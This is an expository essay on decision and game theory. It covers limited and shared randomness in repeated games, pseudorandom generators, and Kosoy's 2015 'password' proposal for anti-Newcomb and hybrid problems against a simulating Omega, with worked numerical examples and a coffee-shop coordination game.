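Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, show that if a two-player zero-sum game requires randomness in a single round, then in any equilibrium of the repeated game, the players need a number of random bits at least proportional to the number of rounds. But if each player has some equilibrium of the single round that gives her a higher payoff than the least the others can force on her, then the repeated game has an equilibrium that uses a fixed number of random bits, however long it lasts. Players in such a game have something to lose by departing from an agreed sequence of moves, so they don't have to hide every move.

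How much a player loses by having too few random bits depends on how much entropy the player has per round. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) study a long zero-sum game in which Alice receives a random symbol *X* before each round and has no other source of randomness. Bob sees a signal *Y* that may reveal part of *X*. They show that the best average payoff Alice can secure depends on the conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*), Bob's remaining uncertainty about *X* after seeing *Y*.

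In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. With one hidden bit per round, she can toss a fair coin each time and break even. With *h* hidden bits per round, where *h* is at most 1, Valizadeh and Gohari's formula gives her an average payoff of −(1 − *h*), so with half a bit she loses 0.5 a round. She can get this result by saving up her bits, tossing a fair coin in half of the rounds and accepting a loss in the rest. If she spread the same entropy evenly, she would have to use a coin that showed one face only 11% of the time, and would lose 0.78 a round.

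The same formula covers leaks. If Alice receives a fair bit every round and Bob sees a random half of them, her conditional entropy is half a bit per round and she again loses 0.5. Valizadeh and Gohari prove that she would do no better if she knew which bits Bob had seen. Without knowing, she can combine her bits into a shorter string that Bob knows almost nothing about. For example, if Bob has seen one of two bits and Alice doesn't know which, their sum is still equally likely to be odd or even from Bob's point of view. Copies of an agent could apply the same rule to a partly leaked string and still get matching results.

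### Pseudorandom bits

Copies can stretch a short shared string into a much longer one if their opponent has limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient observer can distinguish from truly random bits. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Copies that start from the same seed generate the same sequence without communicating.

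The generator doesn't create any entropy, so with a 128-bit seed, about 81 rounds of rock-paper-scissors contain enough information, in principle, to identify the seed. The bits still remain secret because an opponent who tried every seed in turn might have to test 2¹²⁸ of them, which is far beyond any practical computer.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. As Hubáček and colleagues explain, they exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If there are none, then in a repeated two-player zero-sum game, an efficient opponent can exploit any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The opponent gradually reconstructs the player's hidden bits from the observed moves and so earns noticeably more than the game would normally allow, though Hubáček and colleagues leave open how much more.

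Omega can predict an agent by running a copy of it, which takes roughly as much computation as running the agent and doesn't require the power to break a pseudorandom generator. A generator can therefore keep the agent's choices secret from an Omega that knows only the program and the odds. If Omega has a sealed copy, neither a generator nor truly random shared bits can keep the choices secret.

### Coordination concealed from a forgetful opponent

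An opponent may also miss a pattern because it can't remember enough of the game. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) illustrates this with a three-player version of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the third player loses $1 if all three coins match. If the first two players toss separate fair coins, the third loses 25 cents on average whatever she shows. If they use one shared coin that she can't see, she loses 50 cents on average. If she can see it, she shows the opposite face and loses nothing.

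Now suppose they play repeatedly, everyone sees all the moves, and the first two players share no secret at the start. If the third player remembers everything, the others can't make her lose more than 25 cents a round. They may react to earlier moves, but she has seen those moves too, so their next moves are independent given what she has seen. If her memory is limited, they may be able to coordinate using parts of the history that she has forgotten.

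Gilad Bavly and Abraham Neyman show in *Online concealed correlation and bounded rationality* (2014) that strong players can coordinate the moves of weak players and conceal the coordination from an opponent of intermediate strength. A player's strength is the complexity of the strategies it can use, which they model in two ways. In the bounded-recall model, a player's move can depend only on the last *k* rounds. In the other model, each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and it changes state in response to the moves it observes. An earlier version, *Online Concealed Correlation by Boundedly Rational Players* (Neyman and Bavly, 2003), measures concealment by the payoff that the opponent can still guarantee itself.

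This secrecy is weaker than that of a string nobody else can read. All the moves are public, so the result does not show that players can conceal their coordination from an opponent with enough memory to detect the pattern. It relies on repeated play, so it does not help an agent that meets Omega only once. It also does not cover a predictor that runs copies of the players.

Concealment is harder when the opponent has the longest memory in the game, but it is still sometimes possible. Ron Peretz shows in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) that in some games, players can conceal their coordination from an opponent who remembers as many rounds as they do. Bavly and Peretz report that he also found that for any fixed multiple, there are games in which concealment works even if the opponent's memory is that many times longer than the players'.

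Bavly and Peretz show that this advantage disappears as the opponent's memory grows relative to that of the coordinating players. If the players remember at most *k* rounds and the opponent remembers *m*, their concealed coordination per round averages at most a constant times *k*/*m*. The payoff the opponent can guarantee herself is at most a constant times √(*k*/*m*) below what she could guarantee in the single-round game, apart from an error that vanishes as the memories grow. Multiplying her memory by 100 therefore divides the bound on this shortfall by ten. The earlier guarantee, from Bavly and Neyman, required her memory to be exponentially longer than theirs.

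The opponent can extend her memory by choosing moves that encode information about earlier rounds, which keeps that information within the *m* rounds she can remember. But the other players see her moves too, so she has to choose a code that doesn't help them coordinate.

An Omega that can run complete copies of an agent presumably remembers at least as much as the agent does. If Omega remembers far more, the bound suggests that the copies can't rely on its forgetfulness to hide their coordination.

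### Creating secret bits during play

Players can also create shared secrets if they see more of the game than their opponent does. *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) determines how much a team can guarantee itself in a class of such games. As Valizadeh and Gohari describe the model, the team members see one another's moves exactly, while the opponent sees only a noisy version. The team members toss private coins to choose their moves, and the moves that the opponent misses become random bits that only the team knows and can use to coordinate in later rounds. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the team could also see the opponent's signal, but Valizadeh and Gohari prove that the team does equally well without seeing it.

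The team has to balance the payoff it gets now against the secrets it creates for later. Suppose the third player in the coin game sees the other two players' coins in only half of the rounds, at random, and learns her losses only at the end. When the others toss separate coins, she loses 25 cents on average, and they gain one secret bit on average because she misses both tosses half the time. When they use a secret bit to show matching coins, she loses 50 cents, but she sees the bit half the time, so the round uses up half a secret bit on average. Each round with separate coins therefore supplies enough secret bits for two rounds with matching coins. Over a long game with this schedule, the third player loses an average of nearly 42 cents a round, compared with 25 cents if she saw every move.

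If copies of an agent could watch one another while Omega's view was imperfect, they could build up shared hidden bits in the same way, without anyone providing them in advance. They can't do this in Newcomb's problem, because the copy chooses before the agent acts and neither sees what the other does.

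## Problems built against one decision theory, and the password proposal

Shared hidden bits don't help in Newcomb's problem, because Omega's copy holds the same bits as the agent and makes the same choice. The contributor who proposed them had in mind a different kind of problem, in which Omega simulates an agent that follows one particular decision theory, whoever is playing. A player who follows that theory can do worse than everyone else.

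The contributor was Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote on the LessWrong forum as Squark. She made the proposal in the comments on her post *Identity and quining in UDT*, published there on 17 March 2015.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

The post begins with Kosoy's "UDT anti-Newcomb problem" (UDT is updateless decision theory). Omega fills the boxes by the usual rule, but it simulates an updateless agent instead of the player. An updateless player takes one box, as in the ordinary problem, and gets $1,000,000. But the simulated agent takes one box whoever is playing, so the opaque box is always full. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

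Kosoy takes this as a sign that something is wrong with UDT, because an updateless agent about to face this problem would rewrite itself to follow another theory if it could. She does not count it in favour of causal decision theory.

drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) had already described the same situation for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT. It contrasts this simulation problem with a plainly unfair one, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT. In the simulation problem, Omega never checks which theory the player follows. Two players who take the same boxes get the same money, so the problem is decision-determined by Yudkowsky's test.

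Commenters disagreed about whether that makes it fair. One pointed out that every player except a TDT agent knows it isn't the simulation, and that the TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is, not because of anything it decides. Another agreed and concluded that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't cover this kind of unfairness.

TDT agents might avoid the problem by telling themselves apart. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment line that gives the program's name. If Omega announces that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not the simulation and can safely take both boxes. In the follow-up post *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone discussed such tricks and noted two difficulties with them. Each variant of TDT still has a problem of its own, in which Omega simulates exactly that variant. Variants that treat one another as different agents may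 also stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Small changes to the problem also defeat the trick. In one variation, Omega tosses a coin and simulates a causal agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The causal agent always takes both boxes. A TDT player that takes one box averages $500,000, while a causal player averages $501,000. Taking both boxes wouldn't help the TDT player, because the simulated TDT agent would do the same and both players would get $1,000.

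### The precursor's point of view

An updateless agent has to work out which parts of the world its decision controls. It usually does this by quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own source code, and it treats every run of that code as itself. Kosoy argues that the source code alone is not enough to determine this. A programmer who builds an AI and installs it in a robot knows where the AI is, and has no reason to let it regard another machine as itself just because that machine runs the same code.

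She proposes that the agent should reason from its origin. A precursor *P*, which can be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, produces a successor *A*, and the world is a program that outputs a utility *U*. In outline, ordinary UDT looks for the function *f* that maximises

E[*U*, given that *A* computes *f*],

while Kosoy's successor looks for the program π that maximises

E[*U*, given that *P* produces π].

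Both expected values reflect "logical uncertainty", meaning the agent assigns probabilities to the results of computations it can't complete. In the UDT anti-Newcomb problem, the precursor knows that Omega's simulated agent takes one box whatever *P* produces, so it builds a successor that takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Omega could respond by simulating an agent that follows this improved theory. To cover every such response, Kosoy calls the correct decision theory XDT, whatever it turns out to be, and considers an anti-Newcomb problem in which Omega simulates an XDT agent. She expects XDT to take both boxes. The simulated agent then does the same, so the opaque box is empty and the XDT player gets $1,000.

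| Player | Omega simulates UDT | Omega simulates XDT |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| XDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Always takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The correct theory gets only $1,000, but no other player in that column gets more. The precursor can't fill the opaque box by building a different successor, because Omega will simulate XDT anyway. A successor that takes one box would get nothing. If Omega's simulation ran the precursor and used the successor it produced, the precursor's choice would affect the box. Kosoy notes that this would be the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which the successor should take one box.

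Kosoy needed several attempts to turn this idea into a formula. In an early version, a successor with enough computing power might suspect that its precursor had built an agent that reasons exactly like Omega's simulation. Its choice would then seem linked to the simulation's, and it might take one box after all. To break the link, she has the successor imagine that the precursor produces a lookup table, which lists an output for every input and does no reasoning. Such tables would be enormous for realistic inputs, so her equation (4′) replaces them with programs that run under a time limit. The successor spends part of its time searching for the best program π and the rest running π on its input.

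Dai raised a difficulty with all of these formulas. A successor with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and find out which program it really produced. The successor would then have to calculate the expected utility given that *P* produced some other program, which it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested that the successor could calculate the expectations with only as much computing power as the precursor had, and use the rest to search through more programs. She added that she needed to think more about it.

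Dai also saw a connection with a game he had posed earlier. Omega builds two TDT players, and you submit a third program, whose source code Omega's players can read. Two of the three, chosen at random, play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose you submit a program that always defects. An Omega player that is chosen has a 50% chance of facing the other one, so Omega's players average 2.5 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. They therefore cooperate, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays, while a TDT program in its place would cooperate and get 5. Kosoy said that her theories handle this game correctly if you, the submitter, count as the precursor. Omega's players cooperate whatever you submit, so the successor,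 which is your program, defects.

Another commenter worried that agents who reason from their origin would no longer cooperate with copies of themselves. Kosoy replied that two XDT agents with symmetric precursors would still cooperate, because what one precursor produces determines what the other produces. She thinks an agent should treat another copy's choice as linked to its own if the precursor's decision is logically related to that copy, for instance because Omega copied the successor, but not if the two programs are the same only by coincidence.

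### Manfred's objection

A commenter called Manfred did not see why an XDT agent should get only $1,000, since its decision determines what Omega's simulation does and it could get $1 million by taking one box. When Kosoy answered that $1,000 is the most any player can get, Manfred objected that she was assuming her conclusion, because the opaque box is empty only if the correct theory prescribes taking both boxes, which was the point in dispute.

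Kosoy replied by defining the "correct" algorithm as the one a rational precursor should build, meaning that building it yields at least as much as building any other. Only two-boxing meets this condition. If XDT took one box, the opaque box would be full, and a precursor could get $1,001,000 by building a two-boxer instead of $1,000,000 by building an XDT agent. If XDT takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty and no successor can do better than XDT's $1,000.

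Manfred accepted the definition but thought that Kosoy was looking for a fixed point, meaning a choice that remains best once Omega's simulation makes it too. Manfred was looking for a maximum, so he compared what XDT agents would get under each possible definition of XDT. One-boxing gives them the most.

The right method depends on what the precursor controls. Kosoy's precursor builds one player and takes Omega's simulation as given, which is reasonable if Omega wrote its XDT program independently. But an updateless agent ordinarily treats one decision as settling every run of its program, which makes Manfred's calculation the natural one. Under Kosoy's definition, every XDT agent that meets this problem leaves with $999,000 less than it would have if XDT took one box. She can answer that no individual precursor could have avoided the loss.

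### The diagonal problem

A commenter called KnaveOfAllTrades objected that such problems can be built against any algorithm. For any algorithm, one can imagine a world in which a proton beam destroys every machine that starts to run it. The algorithm does badly there, but this only illustrates a "no free lunch" principle that every algorithm fails in some world. Manfred had made a similar point, that Omega can construct a losing problem for any decision algorithm, so it is fruitless to demand one that never loses.

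Kosoy agreed that no theory can be optimal for all problems, but she hoped for one that is optimal for a reasonable class, such as the decision-determined problems. The proton beam falls outside that class because it responds to the agent's algorithm rather than its decision. She then gave a version of the objection that falls inside that class. In her "diagonal" problem, the agent picks one of a finite set of options, and Omega simulates XDT and penalises the agent if its choice matches XDT's.

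If XDT is deterministic, an XDT player always matches the simulation and pays the penalty. Any other player can work out what XDT does and choose differently. The objection can be proved as a theorem for deterministic agents in provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what can be proved. For every decision theory that can be written in that system, there is a fair problem in which players who act as the theory prescribes get the second-best outcome and all others get the best.

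Kosoy proposes to fix this by giving the player random bits that are independent of the simulation's. XDT then picks every option with equal probability. With two options, the simulation picks each half the time, so Omega penalises every player half the time and nobody does better than XDT.

XDT has to pick the two options with equal probability. If it picked one option 70% of the time, an XDT player would match the simulation with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A rival who always picked the other option would match it only 30% of the time. As in Death in Damascus, the bits also have to be private.

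In a reply to another commenter, Kosoy said that formally the program π in equation (4′) should be allowed to be a random algorithm. This allows the successor to randomise but does not ensure that it will. Once Omega's simulation picks each option with equal probability, every option has the same expected payoff, and so does every way of randomising among them. A successor that picks the first program with the highest score might always choose the first option. If XDT worked like that, the simulation would choose the first option too, and XDT would be predictable again. Equation (4′) therefore also needs a tie-breaking rule that makes XDT randomise evenly.

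### The hybrid problem and the password

A commenter called V_V argued that random bits are not enough, because Omega can predict the probabilities with which an agent chooses, and so one can construct a problem that penalises any specific distribution.

Kosoy thought that this doesn't work in either kind of problem they had discussed so far. If Omega runs copies of the player and penalises one stated distribution, the player knows which distribution to avoid. If Omega measures XDT's distribution and compares it with the player's single decision, an XDT with a uniform distribution does as well as any other agent. But she saw that Omega could combine the two methods in a hybrid of the Newcomb and anti-Newcomb problems. Omega would run many copies of both the player and XDT to measure their distributions, and penalise the player if the two distributions were close.

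Private coins no longer protect XDT, because over many runs they reveal the program's probabilities, which are the same for an XDT player and for Omega's own XDT. A rival can avoid this match by using any clearly different probabilities.

Kosoy's solution is to assume that the agent has random bits that all its copies share and that Omega can't read. She interprets this to mean that the precursor "gives the agent a randomly generated 'password' before Omega copies it". The XDT player's copies have this password, but the XDT agent that Omega simulates for comparison (the reference) does not, so the player and the reference can behave differently even though they run the same program.

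To make the best use of the password, XDT also needs private coins. The password selects a probability, and each copy then tosses its own coin with that probability. Private coins alone let an agent randomize over actions. With the password, it can also randomize over probability distributions on those actions, and Omega compares these distributions in the hybrid problem.

### A worked example

Kosoy gives no numbers, so we use our own example to show how the password works. Suppose a player has two actions and takes the first with probability *p*. Omega runs enough copies to measure *p* almost exactly, and penalises the player if its *p* is within 0.05 of the reference's.

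Without a password, XDT uses one value of *p*. Omega finds the same value in the player and in the reference, so it always penalises XDT but never a rival whose *p* differs by more than 0.05.

Suppose instead that the password sets *p* to one of ten values, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, with equal probability. Suppose also that Omega draws one fresh password for the reference and uses it for all the reference's runs. The player and the reference then have the same *p* one time in ten. Otherwise their values differ by at least 0.10, which is too much for a match, so Omega penalises XDT 10% of the time.

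No rival can do better, because every *p* from 0 to 1 is within 0.05 of at least one of the ten values. Omega therefore penalises any rival at least 10% of the time, and 20% of the time if the rival's *p* is halfway between two neighbouring values, as 0.20 is.

XDT can reduce its own penalties further by using twenty values spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Neighbouring values are 1/19, or about 0.053, apart, so two different values still don't match, and XDT's rate falls to 5%. That is the lowest possible rate, because if we divide the range from 0 to 1 into twenty bands of width 0.05, two values in the same band always match, and two independent draws from the same distribution fall in the same band at least one time in twenty. Rivals can't get below 5% either. But neighbouring values would be only just far enough apart, so Omega would need a very large number of runs to tell reliably that they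 don't match.

### Which password the reference holds

The example depends on Omega drawing one password and keeping it for all the reference's runs, which is not stated in the proposal. If Omega draws a new password for every run, the reference takes the first action half the time overall, because the ten values average 0.5. The player's copies still share one password, so Omega measures one of the ten values for the player. Two of these, 0.45 and 0.55, are within 0.05 of 0.5, so Omega penalises XDT 20% of the time, while it never penalises a rival with a *p* of 0.3.

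| Password of the reference | How often Omega penalises XDT (ten values) | How often it penalises the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a password | Always | Never |
| One fresh password for all runs | 10% | 10% |
| A new password for each run | 20% | Never |
| The player's own password | Always | Never |

XDT can solve the version with a new password for each run, but it needs a different policy. Suppose the password is a single fair bit that determines whether all the player's copies always take the first action or always take the second. Omega then measures a *p* of 1 or 0 for the player and about one half for the reference, so the two never match, and XDT needs no private coins. But if Omega kept one password for all the reference's runs, this policy would match the reference half the time, while a rival with a *p* of one half would never match it.

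No single policy is unbeatable in both versions. When Omega draws a new password for each run, a rival can always escape, so an unbeatable XDT must never use a *p* within 0.05 of its own average. If Omega instead keeps one password, a rival that uses exactly this average always escapes, while Omega penalises that XDT at least 5% of the time. XDT therefore has to know which procedure Omega uses, and the claim that the password solves the problem is incomplete until the problem specifies this.

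Giving the reference the player's own password would defeat the proposal entirely, because the reference would then always have the same *p* as an XDT player. A rival that also holds a password could work out the value XDT would derive from it and move 0.5 away. But Omega would have to copy the password from the player into the reference, and the assumption that only the agent's copies have access to the bits rules this out. Omega could avoid reading the password by using a complete copy of the player as the reference, but then every player would match itself, and XDT would do no worse than anyone else. If Omega did this only when it recognised an XDT player, the payoff would depend on the player's theory as well as its decisions, and the problem would no longer be decision-determined.

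### A hidden bit in 2012

Participants in the discussion of drnickbone's problems had met the same ambiguity three years earlier. In another problem from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the player may take one of ten numbered boxes, only one of which contains $1 million. Omega has run several simulations of a TDT agent and put the money in the box that this agent was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered such box if several tie. A TDT agent does best to choose each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and the agent finds it 10% of the time. Anyone else can work this out, take box 1 and win every time.

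One participant suggested adding a random bit to each TDT agent's source code in advance. The bit would determine whether the agent always takes box 1 or always takes box 2. If Omega simulates an agent that always takes box 1, the other nine boxes tie and the money goes into box 2. If it simulates an agent that always takes box 2, the money goes into box 1. A TDT player wins when its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. A causal agent also wins only half the time, because it doesn't know which kind of agent Omega simulated.

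This is a one-bit password, and it works only if Omega's simulations all have the same bit. The discussion also covered a "new-born" TDT agent that acquires a new bit in each simulation. Omega would then see boxes 1 and 2 chosen equally often and put the money in box 3, which no TDT player would choose. If Omega revealed which box the simulated agent favoured, an agent with exactly the same code could do no better than choose at random among all ten.

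The hidden bit is also relevant to drnickbone's doubts about telling variants of TDT apart. A password makes otherwise identical programs distinguishable, as the comment lines do in Alice and Bob. But Omega can't deliberately build a problem against a particular variant if Omega can't read the bit that defines that variant. The variants can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as their program ignores the password in that game.

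### Whether Omega is still a predictor

V_V objected that the password "defeats the purpose of Omega being a predictor". Kosoy disagreed. She wanted a theory that performs optimally on as wide a natural class of problems as possible. Causal decision theory is optimal when payoffs depend only on the agent's actions, and UDT is supposed to be optimal when they depend on the agent's decisions, including those that Omega predicts. She argued that if agents may also have a password, the remaining class is still much wider than causal decision theory's, since it includes Newcomb's problem.

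She is right about Newcomb's problem, where the password already exists when Omega copies the agent, so Omega copies it too and its forecast is still correct every time. V_V's charge fits random bits drawn after Omega has made its prediction. *Cheating Omega*, another LessWrong post, discusses agents that choose this way, using quantum randomness that Omega can't predict. The post points out that if Omega can't do better than chance, the best strategy is to take both boxes, and considers whether Omega could respond with quantum dice of its own.

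Even in the hybrid problem, Omega learns the player's distribution correctly because it runs copies that hold the password, but it can't reproduce that distribution by running a separate XDT agent. V_V is therefore right that an Omega with only the player's source code can no longer predict exactly what the player will do, but an Omega that copies the whole agent still can.

Kosoy's reply is weaker as a defence of the larger aim. The class is wide enough to contain Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't show that any theory is optimal throughout it. The ten-box problem is a counterexample if Omega draws a new password for each simulation. Whatever XDT does with its password, the simulations choose the least likely box with a probability of at most 10%. Omega puts the money in that box, so XDT wins at most 10% of the time. A rival who knows how XDT works can find the box and win every time. XDT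 is therefore not optimal for this problem, which belongs to Kosoy's class because Omega never reads the player's password and the payoff depends only on the box the player takes.

XDT fails here because Omega responds abruptly to small changes in probability. When all ten boxes are equally likely, the money is in box 1. If XDT becomes even slightly less likely to take box 2 than any other, all the money moves to box 2. Suppose instead that each option's expected payoff changes continuously with the simulated agent's probabilities, as it does if Omega bases its choice on a fixed number of simulations that each draw fresh bits. Then at least one distribution is always a best response to itself, by the same kind of fixed-point argument that proves Nash equilibria exist. If XDT uses such a distribution, no rival earns more. In the diagonal problem, this distribution is uniform, and in the XDT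 anti-Newcomb problem, it puts all its probability on taking both boxes.

A narrower claim therefore holds despite the no-free-lunch objection. Private random bits are enough to make XDT unbeatable in problems where Omega compares the player's decision with simulations of XDT, if the payoffs are continuous in this way. With the password, XDT is also unbeatable in some problems where Omega measures the player's distribution as well, such as the hybrid problem. But "unbeatable" means only that no rival does better in the same problem, and Manfred's objection shows that an unbeatable XDT agent can still leave with $1,000.

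### Kosoy's later approach

Kosoy's later work approaches the anti-Newcomb problem without a password. In late 2021 she and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that contains it. She explains the theory in episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022). The theory uses quining, which her 2015 post had tried to avoid.

In a comment on the theory, she observes that a program's definition in terms of its own source code can have more than one solution, so the theory can recommend more than one action. She suggests, without proving it, that one solution may do worse than a causal agent in the anti-Newcomb problem or in Dai's three-player game, while another may do as well. She also no longer thinks that quining excludes agents who don't know their own source code, as humans apparently don't. An agent without access to its own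 code can still follow a procedure that has access to the procedure's code.

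## Copies against an adversary

An agent needs a password in the hybrid problem because Omega compares two probability distributions, which few predictors would have any reason to do. Copies can also gain from shared hidden bits in a more ordinary situation, when they have to agree on something that another player is trying to guess.

### The coffee-shop game

In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. If they randomise separately at each decision point, the guarantee requires perfect recall. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave an example of a game without perfect recall that has no such equilibrium.

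The LessWrong post *Cached correlated randomization* contains a version of Wichardt's game by the user Jessicata. Alice has two copies that run the same program and can't communicate. Each copy goes to one of two coffee shops, and Alice gains 5 if they meet. Bob also picks a shop, and if he turns up where the copies meet, Alice loses 1. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

| Alice's payoff | Bob at the first shop | Bob at the second shop |
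|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the first shop | 4 | 5 |
| Both copies at the second shop | 5 | 4 |
| Copies at different shops | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each copy tosses its own coin and goes to the first shop with probability *p*, while Bob goes there with probability *b*. The copies meet at the first shop with probability *p*², and a meeting there is worth 5 − *b* on average. They meet at the second with probability (1 − *p*)², and a meeting there is worth 4 + *b*. Alice's expected payoff is therefore

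*U*(*p*, *b*) = *p*²(5 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)²(4 + *b*).

For any fixed *b*, this is a U-shaped curve in *p*, so it is highest at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, and having each copy toss a private coin is never a best response. If Bob tosses a fair coin, for example, Alice gets 4.5 by sending both copies to the same shop and only 2.25 by letting each toss a fair coin. Her best response is the first shop if *b* is below one half, the second if *b* is above one half, and either if *b* is exactly one half.

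In an equilibrium, Alice would therefore have to send both copies to one particular shop with certainty. Bob's best response is to go to that shop, but then Alice does better by sending both copies to the other one. So the game has no Nash equilibrium.

The same conclusion follows from comparing what each player can guarantee. Alice gets at least 4 if she commits to one shop, and she can't guarantee more by tossing any private coin. Bob can hold her to 4.5 by tossing a fair coin. A two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium only if these two amounts are equal, and here they differ by 0.5.

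### Causal and evidential copies

The argument treats Alice as one player who chooses a policy for both copies. If the copies and Bob are three separate players, equilibria do exist. In one, all three go to the first shop, and neither copy gains by moving alone, because it would miss the other copy and get 0 instead of 4. In another, all three toss fair coins and Alice gets 2.25.

This difference corresponds to the one between causal and evidential decision theory. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines a weaker kind of equilibrium for each theory by treating a forgetful player as a team of agents who act at different decision points. A causal copy asks what would happen if it alone changed its choice, so it stays at the first shop with Bob. An evidential copy assumes that every copy with the same input will choose as it does, so it expects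 that if it moves, the other copy will move too and Alice will get 5.

As Berker and colleagues point out, evidential equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria when each player has only one input to respond to. The coffee-shop game has no Nash equilibrium, so it has no evidential equilibrium either. If the two copies had different labels, an evidential copy could change its own action without changing the other's. Meeting at the first shop with Bob there would then be an evidential equilibrium, but Alice would still get only 4.

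UDT 1.1 also chooses one policy for all the copies, so it has the same difficulty as Alice. Both of her copies receive the same input, so every deterministic policy sends them to the same shop. If Alice knows that Bob will work out her choice, each shop is worth 4. If she doesn't know this, she has to guess where Bob is likely to be, and Bob may be able to reproduce her guess. Allowing policies that use private coins doesn't help, because Alice never wants to toss one.

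### What a shared bit adds

Now suppose both copies hold the same fair bit and go to the first shop on 0 and the second on 1. They always meet, and if Bob can't read the bit, Alice's expected payoff is

½(5 − *b*) + ½(4 + *b*) = 4.5,

whatever Bob does. Bob can't push it any lower, and if he tosses a fair coin himself, Alice can't raise it. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

Bob responds to the copies' policy without knowing their shared random bits. He has to give one response to both of the fixed policies the bits could select, so he is in the wrong shop half the time. The averaging argument does not apply because it relies on Bob responding to each fixed policy separately. Each would then be worth 4, and so would their average.

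| Bob's position | Alice's best policy | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the program, and the copies share no bits | Either shop, fixed in advance | 4 |
| Knows the program but not the shared bit | Follow a fair shared bit | 4.5 |
| Runs a copy that holds the shared bit | Either shop | 4 |
| Has a fixed choice that Alice knows | The other shop | 5 |

The third row covers the sealed copy. If Bob can run a sealed copy only with probability *q*, Alice gets 4.5 − *q*/2, so even an unreliable secret helps her. In the last row, Bob doesn't respond to Alice, and the copies need no randomness.

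### Storing random numbers in advance

UDT does not provide a coin that two copies can toss together, so *Cached correlated randomization* suggests tossing it beforehand. An agent that expects to play such games can generate a long list of random numbers now and keep it in memory. Any copies made later will have the same list and can use it to randomise together. According to the post, such an agent, called a "UDT1.2" player, should at least reach a Nash equilibrium in games like Wichardt's.

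The argument for this rests on reflective consistency. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not want to replace it with another. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 and foresees the coffee-shop game knows that its copies will get 4 without a common list and 4.5 with one. It would choose to give them the list, so a theory that leaves them without one is not reflectively consistent. Kosoy's precursor supplies a password for much the same reason, except that here the agent acts as its own precursor.

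The author cautions that UDT never specified how an agent should behave against other players, so it is unclear whether the change matters or deserves a version number. Another LessWrong post, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, sets a similar limit. It recommends UDT for games in which all players have the same utility function, where following the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, and its author doubts that game theory can ever be reduced to decision theory. The coffee-shop game is not one of these games, because Bob's goals are the opposite of Alice's.

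One may also doubt that "UDT1.2" is a new theory. Storing random numbers is an action, and an agent that follows UDT 1.1 can take it whenever it expects a net benefit. But it can't go back and store the numbers once the copies have separated, so the remedy works for an agent that anticipates the game, while an agent taken by surprise gets 4.

The copies must also descend from the agent that stored the numbers. Under UDT, every run of a program is an instance of the agent, including two installations that started separately and have never been in contact. Each of these would generate a different list. Copies with a common list must still use the same part of it. They can do this by letting their input determine where to look, but then they will reuse numbers whenever an input recurs.

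A reader of the post suggested a method that needs no stored list. He had practised generating pseudorandom digits in his head, starting from the date and, if necessary, the time, and thought this would be enough for such a game. Two copies that know the date would get the same digits, but Bob knows the date too. If he also knows the method, he can calculate the digits, so they aren't hidden from him.

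### The forgetful penalty taker

The difficulty can arise even when the copies can tell themselves apart, which they cannot do in the coffee-shop game. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a football player taking a penalty who decides between left and right twice, once before the whistle and once just before she kicks. By the second decision, she has forgotten the first. She can shoot successfully only if she picks the same side both times, and the goalkeeper then tries to dive to that side.

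The two decision points are different, so the shooter can follow a different rule at each, but there is still no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. In an equilibrium, both players would have to choose each side half the time, because either would exploit the other's bias. A shooter who tosses a fresh coin at each decision picks different sides half the time and averages a payoff of 0. She could get 1 against that goalkeeper by always choosing left.

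With a mixed strategy, the shooter tosses a coin once before the game to choose between left-left and right-right, and an equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues exclude this option because it would give the shooter a form of memory, which their games are meant to lack. Copies that receive a shared random string before they separate have this same limited form of memory. Neither copy observes what the other did, but both can read the toss that determined it.

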